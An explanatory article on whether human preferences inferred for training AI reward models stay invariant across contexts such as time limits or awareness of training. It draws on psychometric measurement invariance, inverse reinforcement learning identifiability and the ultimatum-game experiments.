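# Testing Whether Inferred Human Preferences Stay the Same Across Contexts

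## What it means for a preference measurement to be invariant

AI developers learn what people want from their ratings, choices and actions. These responses depend on people's preferences, but also on the context, such as the wording of the question, the answer format, the time allowed and the purpose people have in mind. When two contexts give different results, developers have to decide whether the preference changed or only the measurement did. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, have worked on a similar problem for decades, mostly to compare test scores across countries or age groups. They call a measurement *invariant* when the context affects responses only by changing the quantity being measured.

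In a hypothetical study, a developer pays annotators to judge a hundred AI answers. They rate each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and they also pick the better answer in each of a set of pairs. The same annotators judge the same answers twice, once without a time limit and once with thirty seconds for each judgement. The average clarity rating is 5.0 without the limit and 4.6 with it. In one pair, annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 69% of the untimed choices and 60% of the timed ones.

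Ratings from hurried annotators could differ for four reasons. The annotators may value different things when they hurry. For example, a person who wants a thorough answer when they have time may really want a short one when they don't. Or they may value the same things, but one of the criteria no longer reflects what they value, as when people who skim give high marks for clarity to anything with tidy bullet points. They may rate everything a little more harshly. Or they may be less consistent and make more slips. The first is a change in preference. The last two look like artifacts, meaning differences that come from how the developer collected the answers and not from what the annotators prefer. Whether the second is a change in preference or an artifact depends on what the analyst set out to measure.

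Experiments on time pressure suggest that context can change one part of a measured preference while leaving another stable. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, describes work by Lindner and Rose on choices between sooner and later payments. Time pressure left people's long-run discounting quite stable but significantly reduced their present bias, the extra weight they put on having something now. Lindner and Rose attribute this to attention, because hurried subjects looked relatively more at the size of a payment than at its date. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) found that people under time pressure also reacted more strongly to whether the same options were presented as gains or as losses. These studies concern money and risk, so they don't show how having only thirty seconds affects a judgement of an AI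 answer.

### From judgements to a reward function

Developers train a reward model on human judgements so that it can score any response. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the forms these judgements take. Annotators may score a single response, say from 1 to 5, or say which of two responses they prefer, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers mostly train on comparisons. Even when annotators could choose from eight grades of preference, developers have kept only which response won. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

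Actions fit the same mould with a little more work. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether or not anybody laid the options out. Someone who steers a robot around a rug has picked that path from all the paths they could have taken. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, which is evidence that its next move had a low reward. The learning algorithm then looks for a reward function under which the choices people made were probable ones. To do so it needs a rule that links reward to choice, and the usual rule makes an option's probability grow exponentially with its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model:

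$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A} + e^{\beta r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\beta$, the noise scale, measures how consistently choices follow the scores. At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the higher-scoring response almost every time. Suppose A has a score of 1.2, B has 0.4, and $\beta$ is 1. The difference is 0.8, so the probability that an annotator picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69, which matches the untimed result in the example. The timed result, 60%, follows if either the difference in scores shrinks to 0.4 or the scores stay the same and $\beta$ falls to 0.5.

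The formula has no term for the thirty seconds. A developer who pools the two sessions and fits a single reward model assumes that both sets of choices came from the same scores with the same noise. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace this assumption to the standard RLHF pipeline, which relies on annotators having a preference and the task capturing it. They think researchers have debated these premises much less than how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Lambert remarks that the effect of subtle interface changes is not well studied either.

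### The formal definition

Meredith gave the definition that most of the literature uses in 1993. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, restate it for applied researchers. With contexts in the place of groups of people, it reads:

$$F(X \mid \text{latent value}, \text{context}) = F(X \mid \text{latent value})$$

and it has to hold for every possible answer, every latent value and every context.

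$X$ is the recorded response, for instance a clarity rating. The latent value is the unobserved quantity behind that response, here the latent preference, which is how much the annotators value the AI answer they are judging. The context is the session, timed or untimed. The vertical bar means "given". $F$ is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a rating at or below each point on the scale. So among AI answers that annotators value equally, if 30% of the untimed clarity ratings are 4 or lower, then 30% of the timed clarity ratings must be 4 or lower too, and the same must hold at every other point on the scale.

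Since $F$ covers the whole distribution, the equation requires more than equal averages. It fails if hurried annotators give the same ratings on average but with more spread.

The definition allows the latent value to change. If the time limit makes annotators value the answers less, and their ratings fall by exactly as much as that implies, the measurement is invariant even though the sessions differ. *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* uses the standard term for such a real difference in the latent quantity, *impact*. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, explaining that invariance makes scores comparable but not necessarily equal. They also warn that bias can hide a true difference by making the scores come out equal, as would happen if annotators valued the answers less under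 the time limit but marked them leniently enough to offset the drop.

Psychologists usually compare kinds of people, but the same test can compare contexts. Leitgöb and colleagues use an older definition that covers "different conditions of observing and studying a phenomenon", and they count methods of data collection among those conditions. Wu and colleagues include the same respondents at different times. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* applied the test to a questionnaire on tobacco dependence that some people filled in on a screen and others on paper, a difference similar to a change of annotation interface.

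### Intercepts, loadings and errors

To test the definition, an analyst needs a model of how a latent value becomes an answer. The simplest is a straight line for each indicator, an indicator being anything observable that reflects the latent quantity, such as the clarity rating:

$$\text{rating} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{latent value} + \text{error}$$

The intercept is the average rating an annotator would give when the latent value is zero. The loading is how many points the rating rises when the latent value rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the rating, and it averages to zero. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) explains these terms to machine learning readers by describing the intercept as a bias and the loading as the signal about the latent quantity in that item.

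Because the errors cancel, the average rating equals the intercept plus the loading times the average latent value. The fall in clarity from 5.0 to 4.6 therefore means little on its own, since a change in any of these three quantities could have produced it.

| Session and explanation | Intercept | Loading | Average latent value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed | 4.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
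| Timed: annotators value the answers less | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Timed: clarity reflects value less strongly | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Timed: annotators rate clarity from a lower level | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The fourth possibility, lower consistency, would widen the spread of the errors without changing the average. An analyst who has only clarity ratings cannot choose between the rows. Ratings on four criteria help, because a real fall in the latent value should lower all four, each in proportion to its loading. If only clarity falls, the problem is probably specific to the clarity ratings. But if annotators become harsher on all four criteria by amounts that match the loadings, the ratings look exactly as they would if the annotators valued the answers less. No amount of data from the two sessions can separate these two explanations without an outside assumption about what stayed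 fixed.

The usual levels of invariance correspond to the terms of the equation. *Configural invariance* requires that the same indicators reflect the same latent quantities in both sessions. It fails if, for example, tone reflects the same quantity as the other three criteria when people have time but a separate one when they hurry. Leitgöb and colleagues stress that configural invariance alone does not justify comparing any numbers between the sessions.

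*Metric invariance* adds equal loadings. A one-unit difference in the latent value has the same effect on the ratings in both sessions, so the analyst may compare relationships (strictly, covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients). For example, the analyst could test whether annotators' valuation of an answer rises as steeply with its length under a time limit as without one. Instructions might easily disturb metric invariance. In an older experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators checked responses for specific errors and also rated overall quality, while another group rated only overall quality. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with each kind of error. The checklist seems to have made the errors count for more, which would be a change in loadings, but correlations also rise when scores are less noisy,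 so the correlations alone can't show that the loadings changed.

*Scalar invariance* adds the requirement that intercepts be equal across contexts. Analysts need it to compare averages, for example to conclude that annotators thought less of the AI answers when they had thirty seconds. Developers who compare mean scores from two annotation campaigns are assuming scalar invariance, whether or not they have tested it.

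Even scalar invariance does not satisfy Meredith's definition, because the spread of the errors may still differ. Wu and colleagues hold that the spread must be equal too, a level they call strict invariance, while Leitgöb and colleagues accept comparisons of latent averages once scalar invariance holds. In practice, researchers have often tested for less than either standard requires. Wu and colleagues cite a 2000 review of invariance tests in applied psychology, in which 99% of the studies had examined loadings but only 12% had examined intercepts. In the timed session, a wider spread of errors may not matter to someone who wants only the averages, because errors largely cancel over thousands of ratings. It does matter for a reward model, which learns from single judgements, because noisier judgements should get less weight.

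An analyst can also test invariance one item at a time. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when people matched on the latent quantity answer it differently in two groups or contexts. Zhang and Andersson (2026), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*, define DIF as the negation of the definition above, applied to a single item. In their account, uniform DIF means that the intercepts differ, and non-uniform DIF means that the slopes, which correspond to loadings, differ as well. In the last row of the table, clarity loses 0.4 points at every latent value. In the row above it, the loss is larger for better answers, rising from 0 points at a latent value of 0 to 0.4 at 1 and 0.8 at 2.

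### Measuring the answers or measuring the annotators

So far the latent value has belonged to the AI answers, with the criteria as its indicators. Several recent studies of AI judges use this layout but also model the rater separately. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) assigns each text summary a latent quality and separately estimates how severe each rater is and how hard it is to score well on each criterion. Severity means how high a rater's bar is for giving a higher rating, whatever the text. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, do the same for social media comments, with ten survey questions about hatefulness as the items and nine language models as the raters.

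Sachdeva and Boudol's results also show that agreement between two sets of ratings is weak evidence of invariance, because similar rankings can hide differences in how the items work. They built one scale from human ratings and another from the models' ratings, and the two scales put the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916). Yet the items for dehumanization, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the models' scale, which suggests that the models had a far higher threshold for those items than people did.

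In the other layout, the annotators are measured and the prompts are the items. If each prompt comes with one thorough answer and one brief answer, an annotator's choices over many prompts reveal a trait of that annotator, a preference for thorough answers. Each prompt has its own loading, and also its own intercept, because nearly everyone chooses the thorough answer for some prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues propose something similar when they suggest checking whether an annotator takes consistent positions across several items that bear on one value.

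A failed test means something different in each layout, and neither layout is the correct one. Suppose that, in both layouts, annotators really do care less about completeness when they are in a hurry. If the AI answers are the things measured, the completeness rating now reflects an answer's overall value less strongly. Its loading drops, metric invariance fails, and the analyst may well conclude that the instrument stopped working. If the annotators are the things measured, and thoroughness is the trait, the prompts work as before and every annotator scores lower on that trait. Invariance holds, and the analyst reports a change in preference.

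The reverse can also happen. Suppose a prompt has two answers too long to read in thirty seconds and one brief answer, which annotators choose by default. If the analysis measures annotators, the prompt shows DIF, and the remedy is to drop it or allow more time. But if the analysis measures the AI answers, the two long ones get lower ratings on everything, and the model records them as answers that people value less, when annotators just didn't have time to read them.

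This is why the analyst has to fix the layout before running any test, and say what a difference in the latent quantity would mean. Sühr and colleagues say that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct is different in the two groups. Sachdeva and Boudol likewise read poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, and advise against adjusting the model until it fits.

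Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The developer should then rewrite the instructions, whereas if the annotators disagreed because they had different values, it might be reasonable to train a personalized model for each. Asking the annotators again will not reveal the cause of the disagreement, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can answer consistently.

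### Whether there is a stable preference to measure

All of these equations assume that annotators already have a latent value when they begin each session. A long line of work in psychology gives reason to doubt that they always do. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic began around 1970, including one they ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, and each carried some risk of a loss. The gamblers split about evenly when choosing between the bets, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot. So did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

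Economists tried to eliminate such reversals with better incentives and clearer instructions, and for a long time mostly failed. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Reversals occur partly because people give more weight to an amount of money when their answer is also an amount of money. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as dinners and cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In the linear model, the weight on money is a loading that depends on the answer format. Two later studies did eliminate reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but annotation work seldom includes any of these.

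Preference data for AI shows signs of the same instability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who repeated their comparisons three days later favoured the same response in only 68.0% of them, though slips of attention could also produce that figure. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) point out in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* that there is often no ground truth to check a stated preference against.

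The existence of a stable latent value is therefore a hypothesis, which the invariance models assume from the start. An annotator may construct one preference without time pressure and a different one in thirty seconds. The two sessions then have no common latent value on which to match them, so it makes little sense to call the timed answers a distorted version of the untimed ones.

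## Deciding which differences between contexts count as artifacts

Even if annotators have stable preferences, someone has to decide which of their choices reflect those preferences. If annotators in the hypothetical study favour thorough answers when they have time and short ones when they hurry, a test can show that the sessions differ. But the tester has to decide beforehand whether that difference would count as a change in preference, because collecting more choices can't settle the question.

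### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what the person does in every situation. All of the person's skill, bias and carelessness belongs to the planner. An observer sees only what the person does and tries to infer both R and p from that. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so any remaining uncertainty can't come from a lack of data.

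"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. For example, an annotator who always chooses the longer answer might value only politeness, if their planner ignores its reward function and always picks the longer answer. This is an absurd account of a person, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out. If an AI tries to serve this annotator without making assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

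Preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do, does not rule out all the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. Describing either pair takes little more than describing the policy, and no pair that fits can have a much shorter description, because every such pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy.

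A realistic account of a person is probably longer, since it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the realistic pair has a very short code. Their result about the absurd pairs holds for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

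An observer could throw out these degenerate pairs by hand and still face a harder case. Suppose a rational annotator gives a thorough answer a reward of 2 and a brief one a reward of 1, and so chooses the thorough answer. A second annotator has the opposite rewards, −2 and −1, and a planner that always picks the lowest reward, so they also choose the thorough answer. The two will agree on every choice, though one likes thorough answers and the other dislikes them and reliably acts against their own wishes. The observer can't separate them by favoring the simpler description, because the second description is the first with two minus signs added.

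The Bradley-Terry model has the same symmetry. In the earlier example, a noise scale of −1 and a difference of −0.8 would give the same 69% as 1 and 0.8. Developers exclude the negative solution by requiring the noise scale to be positive, which means assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. This is sensible, but it doesn't come from the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

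Their argument applies to a comparison of contexts if the time limit is treated as part of the situation. In one pair of planner and reward, the planner is the same in both sessions and the reward depends on the time limit, while in another, the reward is the same and the planner depends on the time limit. Both pairs can reproduce every answer in both sessions.

None of this makes judgements about preferences arbitrary. People often agree about what others want and when they have slipped, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share normative assumptions. But the tester can't settle which of the two sessions showed the annotators' real views just by asking them, because they would be answering in yet another context, which could affect what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values change with things as small as the order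 of the questions. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

### What other environments add

Observing people in more varied circumstances does resolve some ambiguities. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers infer a reward function from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent on a grid whose shortest path to one square also passes through another. An observer can't tell whether the agent cares about the second square until the walls are moved so that the shortest path no longer crosses it.

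The same idea applies to a shopper whose shorter route home passes a bakery. The shopper may like the bakery, or may only want to get home. Suppose each minute of walking lowers the shopper's utility by one unit, and the bakery is worth some unknown number of minutes. The town then changes the street plan twice.

| Street plan | Route past the bakery | Other route | The shopper takes | Value of the bakery |
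|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | Bakery route | At least −2 minutes |
| Detour near the bakery | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | Bakery route | At least 3 minutes |
| Longer detour | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | Other route | At most 8 minutes |

On the original plan, even a shopper who slightly disliked the bakery would walk past it. After the two changes, the bakery's value to the shopper must be between 3 and 8 minutes, and further detours would narrow the range.

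Amin and Singh prove that, in general, an experimenter who chooses environments well can remove all uncertainty about an agent's rewards except what comes from adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number. Neither change affects behaviour, and they regard the difference as a harmless choice of units, like dollars or cents. Their method finds the agent's best and worst states by offering states in pairs, which halves the number of candidates each time. It then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. But the experimenter must be able to rearrange the environment at will, and the agent must act optimally in every environment, with the same reward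 function throughout.

People don't act optimally, so Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who choose with some randomness. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, for example, there are 30 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three in each situation must add up to 1. The other 10 are undetermined because the observer can't tell whether a person takes an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to. Cao and colleagues show that a second environment can supply the missing numbers if actions there lead to sufficiently different situations, or if the agent discounts the future at a different rate. Then either a single reward function fits both environments, up to a constant, or none does. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse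 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers three environments, and a change in the discount rate alone. Both papers assume that the reward function stays the same, and Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows how noisy the choices are.

If no reward function fits a person's choices in both environments, the person may want different things in the two environments, decide differently in them, or both. The misfit alone doesn't show which, and neither does a failed invariance test.

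A reward function learned in one environment may not carry over to another. Suppose a bakery is open on a random half of days. One shopper values a visit to its street at 4 when the bakery is open and 0 when it is closed, while another values the visit at 2 either way. Both get 2 on average, so they behave identically until the bakery starts opening every day. The visit is then worth 4 to the first shopper and 2 to the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of ambiguity can leave a learned reward function essentially unconstrained wherever actions have new consequences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even slightly different consequences are enough to remove the guarantee that a learned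 reward function will carry over. The 2022 paper suggests combining data from several environments as a remedy.

### When the context changes how people decide

Unlike a new street plan, which changes where each turning leads, a time limit changes something about the shopper. Suppose the shopper is late for an appointment when they meet the first detour, and they take the usual street without noticing the sign. An observer who assumes the shopper made an informed choice will conclude that the bakery is worth at least 3 minutes to them, when they may not care about it at all.

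Adding more street plans won't necessarily reveal the mistake, since hurry can affect the choice on each of them. It also can't rule out a shopper with the opposite reward and the opposite planner, who enjoys every minute of walking, dislikes the bakery, and always picks the route they would enjoy least. That shopper would produce every row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that, in contrast to Amin and Singh's result, observing people in many tasks may not help when they act irrationally in unknown ways.

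Skalse and Abate work out which wrong assumptions about the planner the standard models tolerate. If the developer needs the inferred reward to rank every possible policy correctly, the only error about how people decide that the usual noisy-choice model tolerates is a wrong noise scale, which just stretches or shrinks the rewards. If the developer needs only the best policy, it is enough for that model that people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in either case.

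Extra slips by the hurried annotators may therefore be fairly harmless. If the time limit lowers the noise scale equally for all choices, a model fitted to the timed session alone can still rank the answers correctly. But if annotators who skim give too much credit to tidy bullet points, the model will learn a preference for bullet points. The guarantee also covers only an error in the noise scale that is the same across the whole dataset, so it doesn't apply if hurrying adds slips mainly when the answers are long.

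Developers who need to know how far apart the scores are have less room for error. Skalse and colleagues explain that when choices are noisy, how often people choose one option over another reveals how much better it is, whereas perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order. The inferred size of the difference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the time limit makes people less consistent and the developer doesn't know it, the gaps between the scores will look smaller than they are.

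Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. But to build a model in which people make mistakes under time pressure, a researcher must already have decided that the answers given under time pressure contain mistakes.

### When people know they are training an AI

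Time pressure is a fairly easy case, because many people would trust the unhurried answers more. It is harder to decide when the contexts differ in what people believe their answers will be used for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested such a case with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

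All participants in the experiments played as responders for 24 rounds, with offers between $1 and $6. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. In the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The training group accepted fewer unfair offers, defined as $3 or less, and about as many fair ones. The supposed source of the offer made no detectable difference.

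Participants in the training group might have been protecting their own future earnings. The second experiment therefore included a group who knew that the AI would make offers to other people and never to them. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who were training the AI for themselves. The table gives approximate effect sizes, calculated from the published t-tests and group sizes.

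| Group | Participants (training, control) | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers | Fall in acceptance of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, training for self | 110, 103 | 0.36 standard deviations | None detected |
| Experiment 2, training for self | 127, 101 | 0.62 standard deviations | 0.47 standard deviations |
| Experiment 2, training for others | 107, 101 | 0.69 standard deviations | 0.29 standard deviations |

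The effect on unfair offers is moderate and appeared in both experiments. The effect on fair offers is less certain because it appeared only in the second, where Treiman and colleagues attribute it mainly to offers of $4.

The stakes were very low. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might train an AI less generously if it cost them more. Besides getting different instructions, the training groups saw a webcam icon and a reminder on every round, while the control group did not. Some people in the training groups may have rejected low offers because they felt watched, and the experiments didn't include a group with a webcam but no training.

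Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five experiments and tested whether the effect persisted. They invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained one earlier kept up their changed behaviour, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants. It also quotes Kool's caution that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out".

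*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) followed this up with three experiments on whether people deliberate when they train an AI. According to a short summary of the paper on the site of Prolific, an online recruitment platform, an intuitive process explained participants' decisions better than a deliberative one.

### Which choices show the preference

The control group arguably showed its ordinary preferences, because these participants had only the offer to think about. Treiman and colleagues treat such choices as the baseline and describe people who train an AI as departing from their normal behaviour. A developer who wants an AI to predict which offers people will accept should use the control group's choices, since most people who receive an offer won't be thinking about training data.

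But the people in the training groups were answering a question closer to the one that matters for AI development. They knew that their choices would shape how an AI treats people, and they gave up a little money to make it fairer. The control group's choices are poor evidence of what offers people want an AI to make, because a person may accept $2 as better than nothing while thinking that no AI should make such an offer.

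Both groups may also have shown the same preference. Suppose a participant values a $2 offer at $2 but dislikes its unfairness as much as losing $1.50. Accepting is worth 50 cents and rejecting is worth nothing, so the participant accepts. Now suppose that rejecting also teaches an AI to be fairer, which the participant values at $1. Rejecting is now worth more than accepting, so the participant rejects. The participant's values and way of deciding are the same, but rejecting has a new consequence.

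On this last account, people would go back to accepting low offers once their choices no longer trained anything. They didn't, so new consequences can't explain the whole effect, unless participants doubted that the training was over. Habit would explain the persistence, and habit is part of the planner. However, people who have spent 24 rounds thinking about fairness might also come to care about it more, which would change the reward. If people construct their preferences while they answer, the reminder about training may have shaped those preferences. The finding that people respond intuitively makes it less likely that they were calculating consequences, but a quick reaction can still express what someone values.

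Further experiments could narrow these explanations down. Adding a group with a webcam but no training would show how much of the effect comes from feeling watched, and larger payments would show how much people will give up. But even if a developer knew exactly why people changed their behaviour, they might still not know which behaviour to train on.

### What the annotations are for

The developer can make that choice by asking what the annotations are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, they stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves and can overrule an annotator who disagrees with them. Under *evidence*, annotators know something that the designers don't, either about the facts or about what some community believes or prefers. Under *authority*, annotators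 have a right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects, much as a small legislature would.

Coyne finds all three in published work. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. Coyne classes this as extension. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. Jury learning, a method also from 2022, lets a developer choose which groups of people decide a case and in what proportions. Coyne reads it as a form of authority.

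Coyne doesn't apply these roles to differences between contexts, but they lead to quite different verdicts on the two contexts discussed so far.

| Role of the annotations | A time limit changes the answers | Knowing about AI training changes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Artifact if it moves answers away from the designers' own judgement | Artifact on the same condition |
| Evidence about a fact | Artifact | Artifact |
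| Evidence about a community's preferences | Depends on whether the system will serve people in a hurry | Artifact if the aim is to learn what people ordinarily prefer |
| Authority | Artifact if it stops people from considering the decision | Not an artifact, because people should know what they are deciding |

Artifacts are easiest to identify when annotators are judging facts. A drug dosage is correct or incorrect however long an annotator has to check it, so if the time limit changes the ratings, at least one session contains errors. When annotators are meant to exercise authority over the system, they need the reminder about training. Coyne suggests that the developer should then tell them how their answers will be used, for instance by asking whether the system should be able to produce an output. Without that information, their answers can't easily count as decisions about the system.

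The roles also show that a change in wording can change annotators' answers without any failure of measurement. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are extending the designers' judgement, while those asked what most people would find offensive are giving evidence about a community, so different answers to the two questions don't indicate unstable preferences. Many instructions are less clear. Coyne argues that annotators who have to judge whether an output is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own views. A change of context might then lead some of them to adopt a different role, and the resulting difference in their answers would be hard to interpret under any of the three roles.

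A single project may need annotators in more than one role, and Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. In the hypothetical study, accuracy ratings should serve as evidence about facts. Tone ratings could reasonably extend the designers' judgement, since the designers are entitled to decide how their product sounds. Completeness ratings might serve as evidence about what users prefer. The thirty-second limit could then produce an artifact in the accuracy ratings and a real change in preference in the completeness ratings, even though the same annotators gave both in the same session.

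Choosing a role is a moral and political decision as well as a technical one, and the choice isn't always obvious. Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate where reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. A company could exploit this freedom by presenting its annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the answers. Coyne warns against this because it makes responsibility for harm appear to shift away from the company.

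### Writing the decision down beforehand

The tester should therefore record the decision before seeing any results. Otherwise a team can classify the timed session to suit the model it wants, dismissing the session as careless if it wants long answers or calling it a discovery about what users want if it prefers short, cheap ones. Treiman and colleagues publicly registered the designs of their 2023 experiments before running them, and a tester can include this decision in the same kind of registration.

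The declaration sorts the contexts into three lists. If a context must not matter, the tester treats any difference it causes as an artifact and corrects it or discards the affected data. If a context may matter, the tester can keep the difference and report it as a change in preference. If a context is undecided, the tester reports the difference without a label, and nobody pools the data until the developer decides. The same sorting works for a reward model, using pairs of prompts labelled by whether a user's demographics should affect the answer.

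Putting a context on the second list doesn't make every difference it causes genuine. A time limit may change what people want and also make them harsher or more careless. Since the ratings alone can't always separate these effects, the tester must also state in the declaration what they assume is the same in both contexts. For the hypothetical study, the declaration could read as follows.

> The developer will use these ratings, which measure how much annotators value each AI answer, to train a general-purpose assistant. Accuracy ratings are evidence about facts, tone ratings extend the designers' judgement, and completeness and clarity ratings are evidence about what users prefer. The order of the answers, the annotator's device, and the choice between two sets of instructions that the designers consider equivalent must not affect any of the ratings. The time limit must not affect accuracy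 or tone ratings, but it may affect completeness and clarity ratings, because many users will read the assistant's answers in a hurry. The developer has not decided whether ratings may change when annotators know that they will be used to train an AI, because it has not decided whether to learn what users ordinarily like or how they think the assistant should behave. It assumes that annotators are equally severe when they rate clarity with and without the time limit.

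## Collecting data that can separate context effects from noise

After declaring which differences would count as artifacts, the tester needs data that can reveal them. This is hard mainly because people sometimes answer the same question differently even when the context hasn't changed. The share of answers that change in this way is the *noise floor*. If annotators change 20% of their choices when they have to hurry, the tester can't tell how much of that is due to hurrying without knowing how many choices would have changed anyway.

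### The design in order

The tester first has the same annotators judge the same items in every context. If one group has a time limit and another doesn't, any difference between their judgments could come from the time limit, the people, or both. Random assignment solves this for averages, since large random groups have similar preferences overall, but it can't show whether any individual changed their mind. If the items differ, the judgments may differ because the timed session contained harder items.

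If everyone does the untimed session first, they are more practised and perhaps more bored by the time they start the timed one, and the tester can't separate those effects from the effect of the time limit. So the tester randomises which context comes first, the order of the items, and which answer appears on the left.

Each trait being measured also needs several indicators, and even three are too few to test the straight-line model with one latent value. Three ratings have six variances and covariances, and the model has six adjustable numbers (three loadings and three error variances), so it will fit almost any data. Four ratings have ten variances and covariances, and the model has only eight adjustable numbers, so its fit can be tested. For choices between two answers, the indicators are different pairs of answers that bear on the same trait, such as a preference for thorough answers.

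The tester can separate general harshness from a real fall in value by using anchor items, whose value the tester assumes the context doesn't affect. If annotators have a thirty-second limit, the anchors might be one-sentence answers that anyone can read in time. If hurried annotators rate these lower too, they have probably become harsher. Choosing anchors is difficult because the tester has to rely on this assumption before there is data to support it.

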